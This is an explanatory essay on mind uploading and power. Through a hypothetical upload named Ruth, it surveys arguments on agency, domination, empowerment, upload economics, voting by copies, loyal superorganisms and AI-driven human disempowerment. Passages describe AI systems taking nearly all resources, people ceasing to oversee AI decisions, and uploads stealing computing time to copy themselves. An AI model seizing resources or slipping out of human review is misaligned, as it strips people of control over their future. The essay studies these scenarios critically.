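### Is running a mind the same as deciding for it?

The danger discussed so far is what the company might do to Ruth. Someone could also worry that the company takes her decisions away just by running her, because its machine carries out every step of her thinking.

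Nesov (2025), in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, argues against a more extreme version of this worry, in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, runs the world they live in. He points out that the laws of physics already carry out everything people do, and we don't conclude that physics makes their decisions. To have agency, a person must have influence over her own actions. She doesn't automatically lose agency when something else predicts those actions or carries them out.

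He compares this to a computer running a program. If a program for long division gives 13 when it divides 91 by 7, the program determines that answer. A machine that gives 14 has failed to run the program, not overruled it. An earlier post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), makes a similar comparison with an optimising compiler, which turns a programmer's code into faster code for the machine. The original code still explains what the machine does, even if someone has since deleted it. In the same way, if the server runs Ruth faithfully and she rejects a bridge design, Ruth made that decision and the server didn't, just as the potassium in her neurons didn't make her decisions when she had a brain.

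Unlike a program for long division, a person changes in response to what happens to her. Ruth might become a recluse or a politician depending on whom she met, and a clever enough host could choose whom she met. Nesov deals with this by considering all of a person's "hypothetical histories", the detailed life stories she could have under every possible set of influences. Each story depends partly on events, but the complete collection depends only on the person, because it already includes every possible set of events.

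Suppose the company wants to know whether Ruth would choose to go on checking bridges for another fifty years. In one history she takes a year off before she answers, and in another she talks it over with her sister. In a third, a manipulative salesman works on her for a month, and in a fourth, a technician edits her to love the work. Nesov would discard the last two because they aren't really about her decisions. What Ruth does across the remaining histories is the standard for what she would legitimately decide. A salesman who manipulates the real Ruth can't corrupt this standard, because it includes histories in which he never turned up.

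Somebody still has to decide which histories count and how to combine Ruth's answers when she says yes in some and no in others. Nesov thinks these judgements should mostly come from decisions she makes within the histories themselves, so that the final answer supports the assumptions used to reach it. This might give several answers, or none, and he leaves the details open. Uploads also raise a practical problem, because the most obvious way to find out what Ruth would do in a detailed history is to run a copy of her through it, and the copies might object to being used this way.

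A reader of the essay objected that a superintelligence would undermine free will in a different way, because people would defer to it and never develop their own skills, perhaps including control of their short-term urges. Nesov replied that he was addressing a different claim, that people would naturally become unnecessary even for deciding what they wanted. His construction answers that claim, because anyone who wants to follow Ruth's decisions has to consult what Ruth would decide, and in some of her histories she has no AI to rely on.

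But the reader had a good point. If the company's assistant plans Ruth's days for ten years, she may forget how to plan one herself. There will still be a fact about what she would have chosen with more practice, but it will help her only if somebody powerful finds it out and acts on it.

Several readers of the 2024 post made a stronger objection, that whoever controls what a person sees and hears can control what she decides. One compared this to a cook, who clearly boils the water in a kettle without directing individual molecules. The company's thousand rehearsals are a version of this control that requires patience instead of superintelligence. Nesov replied that manipulation strong enough to control a person's decisions would warp her so much that she would no longer be there to make them. Another reader asked about someone who obeys a cult leader in everything. Such a person still seems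 to be choosing to obey, and could stop.

Ruth is more like the cult follower than like someone who has vanished. After the rehearsals she has the same abilities and values as on Sunday, and has had one well-chosen conversation. If we say she is no longer there, we can still claim that nobody ever takes a person's decisions from her, but only because we have redefined what happened to Ruth. Nesov admits that his view is more useful for saying what we should want from a superintelligence than for making sure we get it. He is right that hosting alone doesn't take away Ruth's agency, but he assumes that the host runs her faithfully, and the host-control argument was about what happens if it doesn't.

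### A host that never interferes

On the account of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit defends, Ruth may be unfree even if the company treats her kindly. This could be so even if it has never edited her, never copied her and never paused her without asking, and even if it gives her interesting bridges to work on and sends her sister flowers.

Pettit says that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. "Arbitrarily" roughly means whenever it likes and without having to consider the other's interests. A slave whose master is too good-natured to give orders is still a slave, and will probably spend a lot of time keeping the master good-natured. Ruth might similarly start laughing at the technicians' jokes to stay on good terms with them.

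Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account to argue that even a benevolent superintelligence would make us unfree. He compares people in such a world to pets, which remain under their owners' control even when the owners are kind. The comparison suits hosted uploads at least as well, because the company already has Ruth on its server, while a superintelligence would need some way to interfere in people's lives.

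Sparrow and Nesov reach very different conclusions about living under something stronger, but they mostly answer different questions. Nesov asks whether Ruth's decisions are her own, and Sparrow asks who could override them. Her decisions can be entirely her own now and still depend on the company's permission.

They do disagree about how far physics is a good comparison. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay mainly about how small a share of the world's resources people might end up with, Nesov notes that physics governs us down to the last detail without coercing us. But nobody can change the laws of physics, whereas the company has shareholders and could get a new chief executive who decides to cut uploads' holidays. On Pettit's account, that possibility is what makes Ruth unfree.

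Domination, in Pettit's sense, requires the power to interfere with someone as one pleases. If the ability to interfere were enough, nobody would ever have been free, because nearly everyone could interfere with nearly everyone else. Ruth's old neighbour owned a shotgun, but he couldn't use it as he pleased, because the police would have come. This makes domination a matter of degree, so Ruth doesn't need to own her server to be free of it. She needs rules that the company can't break with impunity, and somewhere else to go. Those rules are hardest to enforce against copying and silent editing, so even a well-protected upload would be somewhat more exposed to domination than Ruth's neighbour was.

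Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers Sparrow by arguing that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. A dying person might well agree, and prefer a kind host to no host. That gives them a reason to accept a loss of freedom, but doesn't show that there is no loss. The argument also helps Ruth less than it would help someone under a super-AI whose friendliness was guaranteed, because the company's friendliness depends on who runs it.

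### How many choices get through?

Neither account tells us how much power Ruth has lost. There is a mathematical measure that might, at least in a simple case.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information that its actions can carry into what it later observes. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If A is the agent's sequence of actions and S is what its sensors register afterwards, then

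empowerment = max I(A; S),

where I(A; S), the mutual information, is how many bits S gives on average about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a telephone line, so it is as if the agent were sending messages to itself through the world.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when each action has only one possible outcome, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach and tell apart. Sixteen such outcomes give log2(16), or 4 bits. Having many possible actions doesn't help if they lead to the same places. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. It has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but on open ground these lead to only 61 squares, so its empowerment is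 about 5.9 bits, and walls would lower it further.

The empowerment measure counts only influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, even indirectly, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

The measure was developed for simple agents in simulated worlds, not for uploads, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose that when Ruth had a body, a typical decision gave her 16 options, all of which worked. As an upload she is quicker and better informed, and she can think of 256. But the company cancels some of her choices at random, regardless of which option she picks, and she sees a message each time.

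When a choice goes through, its result tells her which of the options she picked, which is worth at most log2(options) bits. When the company cancels it, the message tells her nothing about which option she picked, because it would have been the same for any of them. So on average,

empowerment = (1 − cancelled share) × log2(options).

*Exercises to calculate channel capacity*, a set of worked problems in information theory, proves this for a channel with four inputs. Its capacity is 2(1 − *p*) bits, where *p* is the chance of losing the message. The same proof works for any number of inputs.

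| Ruth's situation | Options | Share cancelled | Empowerment per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 16 | None | 4 bits |
| Upload with a host that never cancels | 256 | None | 8 bits |
| Upload with a host that often cancels | 256 | 50% | 4 bits |
| Upload with a host that usually cancels | 256 | 75% | 2 bits |
| Upload with a host that always cancels | 256 | 100% | 0 bits |

When the company cancels 75% of Ruth's choices, she is more capable than she was before the scan, because she can think of and carry out 16 times as many things, but she is only half as empowered. The company has to cancel more than half of her choices before she is less empowered than she was in her body, so a capable enough upload could face a good deal of interference and still be more empowered than before.

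How the company interferes matters as much as how often. Suppose it always blocks the same 192 options and never touches the other 64. It still blocks 75% of the options, but Ruth can now plan around it. She can reach 64 different results plus the cancellation message, for a total of 65 outcomes, or about 6 bits. This fits Pettit's view rather well, because an arbitrary host takes far more power from her than one that follows a rule she knows.

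Interference reduces her empowerment more when the company doesn't tell her about it. Suppose the company replaces 75% of her choices, each with one of the other 255 options picked at random, and sends no message. Her observations then carry much less information about her choices, and her empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 1.2.

All these figures are per choice. Suppose Ruth now runs ten times faster and sees a separate result for each choice. In the time she once took to make one choice worth 4 bits, she makes ten worth 2 bits each, so she is five times as empowered per hour as before, but half as empowered per choice. The right figure depends on what she is doing. Someone who places a lot of small orders will care about the hourly figure, but if Ruth wants to leave the company, she has one important choice to make and a 75% chance that the company will cancel it.

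### What the measure leaves out

Empowerment doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly this can mislead. They imagine a person with one of four goals and a robot that can help or hinder. In the first arrangement, the robot blocks all four goals but lets the person play with a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the switches don't work but the person can reach any of the goals. The person can reach one of the four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore much higher in the first arrangement, even though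 the person can't reach any of the goals there.

A host could keep a promise about how many options Ruth has and still reduce her power. For example, it could take away her telephone and give her ten thousand kinds of wallpaper for her simulated office.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that is based on the goals a person might have. It calculates her chance of achieving each goal if she tried, then combines those chances into one score. The switchboard gets the worst possible score and the second arrangement gets the best. This measure is closer to what most people mean by power, but somebody has to list the goals, and if Ruth's host wrote her list, it could leave out moving to another host.

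Even when a person's goals affect what happens, she may not get what she wants. In another of their examples, people pursue one of two goals, and one interface gives them that goal 90% of the time. A second interface swaps the results, so nobody ever gets the one they pursue. An observer could learn exactly as much about people's goals from either interface. Empowerment would also stay the same after such a swap. If the company's software always approved the bridges that Ruth rejected and rejected the ones she approved, her actions would still make a visible difference, so her score would be as high as before.

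The measure also leaves out domination. If the company hosting Ruth could cancel everything but never did, she would still have the full 8 bits, as if she owned the server. Adding an estimate of how likely the company is to start cancelling wouldn't capture domination, because Pettit's point is that she is unfree however small that chance is. The measure also misses secret copying, because it changes nothing that Ruth can observe.

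Even a drastic silent edit may not change a mind's measured empowerment. Salge and colleagues explain that the calculation assumes an agent can take any of its possible actions, regardless of which it would actually take. Suppose a technician edits Ruth so that she always chooses the first option on any list. All 256 options still work, and each would still have its own visible result if she chose it. Her empowerment is therefore still 8 bits, even though she now approves whichever bridge the company lists first.

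## How would uploading shift power between uploaded people, other people and AI systems?

Even if the company never interferes with Ruth, other minds may be gaining power faster than she is. Suppose she runs ten times faster than she did in her body, while Omar, an engineer who used to be exactly as good as she was, runs a thousand times faster. Ruth has more power than before, because she can finish ten weeks' work in one. But her share of the pair's work has fallen from half to about 1%.

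Omar's speed does her no harm if she wants to read more novels, but it does if they both want the contract for the city's new bridge. Only one of them can have it, and he will have submitted a design before she finishes reading the brief. Elections, auctions and wars are more like competing for the contract.

### A dollar an hour

In his Extropy essay, Hanson assumes that uploads arrive before anyone can program a human-level AI, so human work is still worth paying for. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start from scratch because the original would keep her job, spouse and paintings. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's wages would give it a life worth living, and she might agree even if the copy had to start in debt for its own hardware.

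An uploaded contract lawyer keeps agreeing to be copied until fees fall so low that another copy's life would no longer seem worthwhile to her. A few uploads who think like this are enough to push fees down that far, because their copies don't need a childhood or a law degree. Fees end up near the lowest wage that any one of these uploads will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of that upload. This could happen even if most uploads refused to live on so little, because the ones who accepted would be the ones who multiplied.

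Suppose an uploaded bridge inspector costs $1 an hour to run, while a biological inspector needs $10 an hour to pay for food and rent. Before uploads arrive, the job pays $30 an hour. At that wage a copy earns thirty times what it costs to run, so people keep making copies, and the added competition pushes the wage down. When the wage reaches $9, biological inspectors can't live on it, but a copy still earns $8 an hour more than it costs, so copying continues until the wage is close to $1.

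A biological inspector who works 2,000 hours a year now earns $2,000 but needs $20,000. If she has no savings, she cannot cover the other $18,000. She would need $360,000 in investments that pay 5% a year to cover it. Hanson thinks fast uploads might push interest rates up, and at 20% she would need only $90,000.

The inspectors' customers gain because they pay a thirtieth of the old price. The uploads don't get rich, because they spend the whole dollar on upkeep, part of which is profit for whoever owns the hardware. If electricity and repairs cost 60 cents of that dollar, the owner makes 40 cents an hour from each copy, or $400,000 an hour from a million copies.

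The few people copied most can also do well, at least as families of copies. If Ruth's copies inspect bridges 20% faster than anyone else's, customers will pay up to $1.20 for an hour of a Ruth. A million Ruths could then make $200,000 an hour after costs, which would make the family rich but give each Ruth only 20 cents an hour to spend on herself. They could earn this only if they didn't make so many copies that they undercut each other, and Hanson expects some families to centralise decisions about copying for this kind of reason.

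| | Compared with before | Compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of hardware | Richer | Ahead |
| The Ruths as a family | Richer | Ahead |
| One copy of Ruth | Poorer than the original was | Behind |
| Biological person with investments | Probably richer | A smaller share of a bigger total |
| Biological person with only her wages | Can't make a living | Behind |

Hanson argues that total wealth would rise enough to make almost everyone better off. If most biological people owned shares, including shares in the firms that lend uploads money for hardware, their investment income would rise by more than their wages fell. To help people who hadn't invested, he prefers taxing uploads and copies to banning them. He admits in a footnote that, if we count each copy as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

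He also thinks delay would increase inequality. Computers would keep improving while politicians argued, so the first few dozen people to upload could make billions of cheap copies and fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance.

### Would uploads let other people keep their investments?

In Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, some biological people live at the margins of the uploads' society on income from investments. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that this is too optimistic. Uploads much cleverer than their biological shareholders would probably find a way to take all of that income, and biological people would then die out unless the uploads gave them some sort of welfare.

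Hanson's Extropy essay had already considered a similar worry, that uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize other people's capital. He replies that short people could likewise try to kill all the tall people, but blond people might be the next target, and short people have tall friends. He argues that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners, so he recommends letting uploads live, work and borrow alongside everyone else. He also warns against taxing uploads especially heavily, which would limit how much his own tax could raise.

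Uploads would own property too, so the fear that theirs could be taken next would give them a good reason to respect property in general. It would be a weaker reason to respect biological people's property, because people who think a thousand times faster than the rest would be easier to treat as a separate group than, say, tall people, who think at the same speed as short people and have no obvious height cutoff. Friendships between fast and slow thinkers would also be hard to keep up. If each copy had a vote, uploads could take from biological people without violence by passing a tax on dividends.

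### One vote per original person

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley proposes a rule that would prevent this: everyone who was once a biological individual counts once, however many copies of them exist. If the scan destroyed the brain, the upload inherits the original's vote, and any copies must share it. Ruth could otherwise win every election in a city of 100,000 voters by making 100,000 copies of herself. Under the rule, each Ruth would have about a hundred-thousandth of a vote.

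Dearnaley thinks the rule fits people's sense of fairness, and that uploads must have rights because hardly anyone would volunteer to become a slave, except perhaps to escape death. A commenter on the essay doubts that fairness is such a strong force, noting that slaves and other nearly powerless people have often been the majority and that no country today lets every human being vote. Dearnaley answers that such unfairness is too dangerous in advanced societies, because a few angry people with technical skills could do enormous damage. The commenter replies that someone could power down the troublemakers among the uploads, or copy them less often. That reply is a good one for uploads who run on other people's hardware, so a vote might not protect them for long.

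The rule also works badly for copies that have grown apart. If one Ruth spends twenty years in another city, she will have friends and interests there that the other Ruths don't share, and a hundred-thousandth of a vote will do little to protect them. Dearnaley applies the same sharing to moral worth, which is harder to accept, because 100,000 conscious Ruths in pain seems much worse than one person in pain.

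If somebody stole Ruth's file and ran a million copies that shared her vote, she might lose nearly all of it without knowing why. A law could instead give the whole vote to one of them, and Dearnaley leaves open how a family of copies should divide or assign it.

### The race to be cleverest

Equal votes wouldn't keep power equal if some voters could outwit all the others. Dearnaley thinks this would happen with uploads because they wouldn't be aligned with other people or with each other. In AI research, an aligned system is roughly one whose goal is the good of the people it serves. By Dearnaley's standard, a truly aligned agent would have no self-interest and would want to survive only so that it could go on helping. Ordinary people don't meet this standard, which is why they have police and locks.

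Having human values would not guarantee that uploads are safer than AI systems, though some people hope it would. A person can have human desires without caring about other people's, and Dearnaley gives Stalin as an example. A faithful emulation of a selfish person would also be selfish.

If uploads can enhance themselves, each has a reason to do it before the others. Dearnaley imagines that you upload early and raise your IQ to 1,000, but somebody with Stalin's morals reaches 10,000. You would be far more capable than before, but completely at his mercy. He wouldn't settle for a virtual palace, because dictators also want obedience and admiration, and they make too many enemies to retire safely. Dearnaley concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI. He thinks only an aligned superintelligence, at least twice as clever as the cleverest upload, could enforce the law.

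The race will have one winner only if somebody gets too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. If Hanson is right that early uploads would be hard to improve beyond a few tweaks, the race would start slowly, and rivals could buy or steal each improvement. Ruthless people don't always win, either. A reader of Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* observes that the average chief executive of a trillion-dollar company is less ruthless than a mid-level drug dealer. Another reader attributes this to states and laws, which tends to support Dearnaley, since uploads would need police who could keep up with them.

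His own solution doesn't end the race, though, because people would compete instead to decide which laws the superintelligence enforced.

### Groups of copies

Copies of one person might agree not to race each other. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. For example, a tired member accepts deletion so that a fresh one can use its hardware. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks, but even a small advantage would be decisive once wages had fallen to the cost of hardware. If a superorganism gets 10% more work out of each machine, it can pay $1.10 an hour for a machine when independent uploads can pay only $1, and so outbid them until they have no hardware to run on.

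Loyalty might matter more than productivity. A superorganism could exhaustively test how loyal a saved copy was, run as many copies of it as needed, and replace each one before experience changed its loyalties. Shulman suggests that billions of such copies could staff an army, a police force and a civil service, perhaps with a separate copy watching each of the other residents. A government could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Some dictators have fallen because their soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, but a dictator with an army of copies could test in advance whether they would refuse and, if so, use a different saved copy.

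Such a government might also start wars that other governments wouldn't. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Ordinary individuals would face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the deaths as routine deletion and replace the lost members on new hardware built with the spoils.

Shulman also describes how the same loyalty could make treaties easier to enforce. Rival superorganisms could send joint teams to inspect each other's territory, then return every inspector to a saved state so that none took any secrets home. So coordinated copies could make it easier for somebody with terrible values to take over the world, but they could also stop a competition in which everyone makes risky changes to their own minds for fear of falling behind.

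Hanson is unconvinced in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Values usually match well within a brain or a small team but much less well across a nation, which suggests to him that they become harder to match as groups grow. Constantly going back to one saved copy would also slow innovation. If one copy of Ruth learned about tunnels and another about dams, there might be no easy way to combine them into a Ruth who knew both. And uploads could get most of the productivity gains through property, contracts and trade. For example, an upload could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay for its own running. Hanson concludes that organisations of emulations might be somewhat bigger than today's, but sees no reason to expect them to cover the world.

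This reply is strong for bridge inspectors but weaker for soldiers, because contracts need somebody to enforce them, and nobody could enforce them in a war between the two biggest powers. A dictator might also accept a police force that learned slowly if it never changed sides.

An upload could also escape the dollar-an-hour economy by breaking into other people's computers and running copies of herself there for free. The number of copies would then depend on her hacking skill rather than her earnings. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, but could destabilise world politics if computing time was easy to steal. They give some arguments that computers can be made secure. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers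 would make its effects more gradual. Computers have become much faster since 2014, so some of that safety is already gone.

### Do people have to upload to keep up with AI?

Hanson's economy of uploads would last only until human-level AI became as cheap as they are. AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation since he wrote his essay in 1994, so that economy may never exist. An AI system that could inspect bridges for 10 cents an hour would undercut uploads, just as uploads would have undercut people who need $10 an hour.

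Some advocates see AI as the main reason to upload. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues for emulation in the context of constant competition and natural selection. In his IEET essay, Cortese says he would prefer to extend his life with biotechnology if it weren't for self-improving AI. He advocates gradual uploading because he fears such AI would leave humanity behind, though he hopes uploading won't prove necessary. He thinks the ability to change the world roughly follows intelligence, so people need to be on an equal footing with AI to control their own future.

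Uploading could give people some of an AI's advantages, such as speed and copying, but it probably wouldn't make them equal to AIs. A brain emulation has to spend computing power on simulating neurons, while engineers can design an AI to suit its chips. Cortese accepts that people can't safely change themselves as fast as an AI can, because he thinks they have to change gradually to survive the process. Suppose Ruth and an AI start out equally capable, and each month the AI improves by 10% and Ruth by 5%. After two years, Ruth's ability has grown 3.2 times and the AI's 9.8 times, so she has about a third of its ability. She has still gained on her sister, who hasn't improved.

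Uploading would also have to arrive in time, and trying to hurry it might backfire. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* grants that an accurate human emulation could improve itself and might then stop a dangerous AI. But researchers would first have to work out how to emulate parts of the brain, and AI developers could use those partial results immediately. On this view, solving nearly all of the problem would be wonderful, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would do harm, and a research programme is much more likely to stop in that range.

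Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a more reassuring conclusion from Koene and Sandberg. They think emulation research may not help AI much, because researchers might copy a brain without understanding its algorithms.

In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, one commenter calls copying a brain without understanding it totally impractical, and says that even the fastest modern computer can't simulate every transistor of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time. If brains are similar, a team that could run a human emulation at a useful speed would know a lot about how intelligence works, and AI companies would want to hire them. The commenter would still like more brain mapping, because it might show where drives such as compassion come from and so help people build kinder AI. But the commenter expects people with enhanced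 intelligence to get better at making AI powerful as well as at making it safe, so the plan to keep up with AI would leave everyone roughly where they started. The same would probably be true of fast uploads.

### Twelve stars each

People might lose power to AI and still live well. Nesov thinks the most likely outcome is what he calls permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives comfortably on a tiny share of the universe's resources and never gets any more. His very rough odds are 20% for extinction, 2% for humanity getting a significant share and 1% for various worse fates, which leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment.

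He expects the comfort because a superintelligence would have no use for people. Farmers treat animals badly because they benefit from it, but a superintelligence would gain nothing by treating people badly. Looking after them would take almost none of its resources, so it would only have to care a little. Most of us would want to save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out if we could do it easily and safely, and AI systems that learned from human writing might feel the same about us.

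Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If AI systems took all but one of them and left humanity a galaxy of 100 billion stars, each of 8 billion people could have about 12 stars. Everyone would then be richer than anyone has ever been, even though humanity would own only one part in 4 billion of the reachable galaxies.

Uploading wouldn't get anyone out of this position. When Nesov writes about the future of humanity, he includes minds that are no longer biological, and even minds that were never human but grew out of our civilisation. Matter limits them all, because a given amount of it can do only so much computing. Ruth could get more out of her twelve stars than her sister could, since she doesn't need farmland. She could use the computing power for speed, copies or better thinking. But once she had the best possible technology, she could grow only by getting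 more matter. The AI systems would have the same technology and billions of times as much matter.

Nesov suggests that a superintelligence in a hurry to use the Earth's resources might find it most efficient to digitise everyone, then upload them or rebuild their bodies when it was more convenient. In that case, people would become uploads because they had lost power to the AI, and they would have to wait for it to run them.

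Several readers of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* think it is too hopeful. One calls permanent disempowerment a very fragile balance, because an AI would let people die out if it valued them slightly less and share power with them if it valued them slightly more. Another borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Billionaires don't give you a couple of dollars, though they could easily afford to. An AI that surrounds the sun with machines to collect its energy might likewise not leave a gap to light the Earth, though doing so would take a similarly small share of its resources.

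Nesov replies that billionaires can't afford to help with every small problem of that kind, whereas humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous cause. The reader answers that people have treated indigenous peoples and other species badly, and that an AI might decide that storing your brain scan counts as saving you. Nesov accepts that his argument fails if the AI doesn't care at all, and that needing few resources to save humanity helps only up to a point. His odds therefore depend heavily on AI systems caring a little about humanity, which is the part of his argument with the least evidence.

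Another reader asks why a superintelligence would want so many galaxies, when human traditions of wisdom often recommend moderation. The usual answer is that greedy minds would outgrow moderate ones unless something stopped them. The lawyer's copies came to dominate contract law this way. The same reasoning would apply to competing AI systems, but it doesn't show that a single AI with no rivals would be greedy.

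Nesov would prefer people not to build such a rival yet. The expansion of the universe puts about one galaxy out of reach every few years, so waiting a thousand years might lose a few hundred galaxies out of 4 billion. If countries could agree to wait, there would be no rival that people had to upload to keep up with. Agreement would be hard to reach, but it doesn't require inventing uploading first.

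### Giving power away

People might also hand over power willingly. If Ruth asks for wages, a vote and the right not to be paused, many people will think she deserves them, especially if they knew her before the scan. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey predicted that within a decade of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support giving them basic protection from harm, and about a third would support wider civil rights. A court might also grant rights with a single ruling, and they would be hard to take back. If uploads could then vote, own property and copy themselves freely, they might end up running the country without anyone doing anything wrong.

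Uploads might treat biological people badly even if both groups had the same values. If $10 supports one biological person or ten uploads, and all of them are equally happy, an upload who wants to do as much good as possible has a reason to spend it on uploads. But few people think only this way. Families pay for their grandparents' care without asking whether the money could make more children happy, and an upload of a loving granddaughter would presumably do the same.

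Rights wouldn't necessarily make uploads powerful. If competition keeps their wages near a dollar an hour, they will have little money to spend on politics. If they strike, an employer can hire new copies of someone who dislikes unions.

AI systems could gain control without having any rights. A company that lets an AI approve its contracts overnight will outcompete one that waits for a manager to read them, so managers will face pressure to stop reading. A manager who was a fast upload might keep reviewing contracts for longer, until she too became the slowest part of the process. Governments look after people partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and an upload whom nobody needed would lose that protection, just as someone who had not uploaded would.

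Separate jurisdictions could give digital minds rights without giving them control over everyone else's government. Biological people could govern the Earth, and digital minds could govern the rest of the reachable universe. Each group could visit and trade with the other but vote only at home. Ruth would need a visa to visit her sister, whose share of the universe would be much less than twelve stars.
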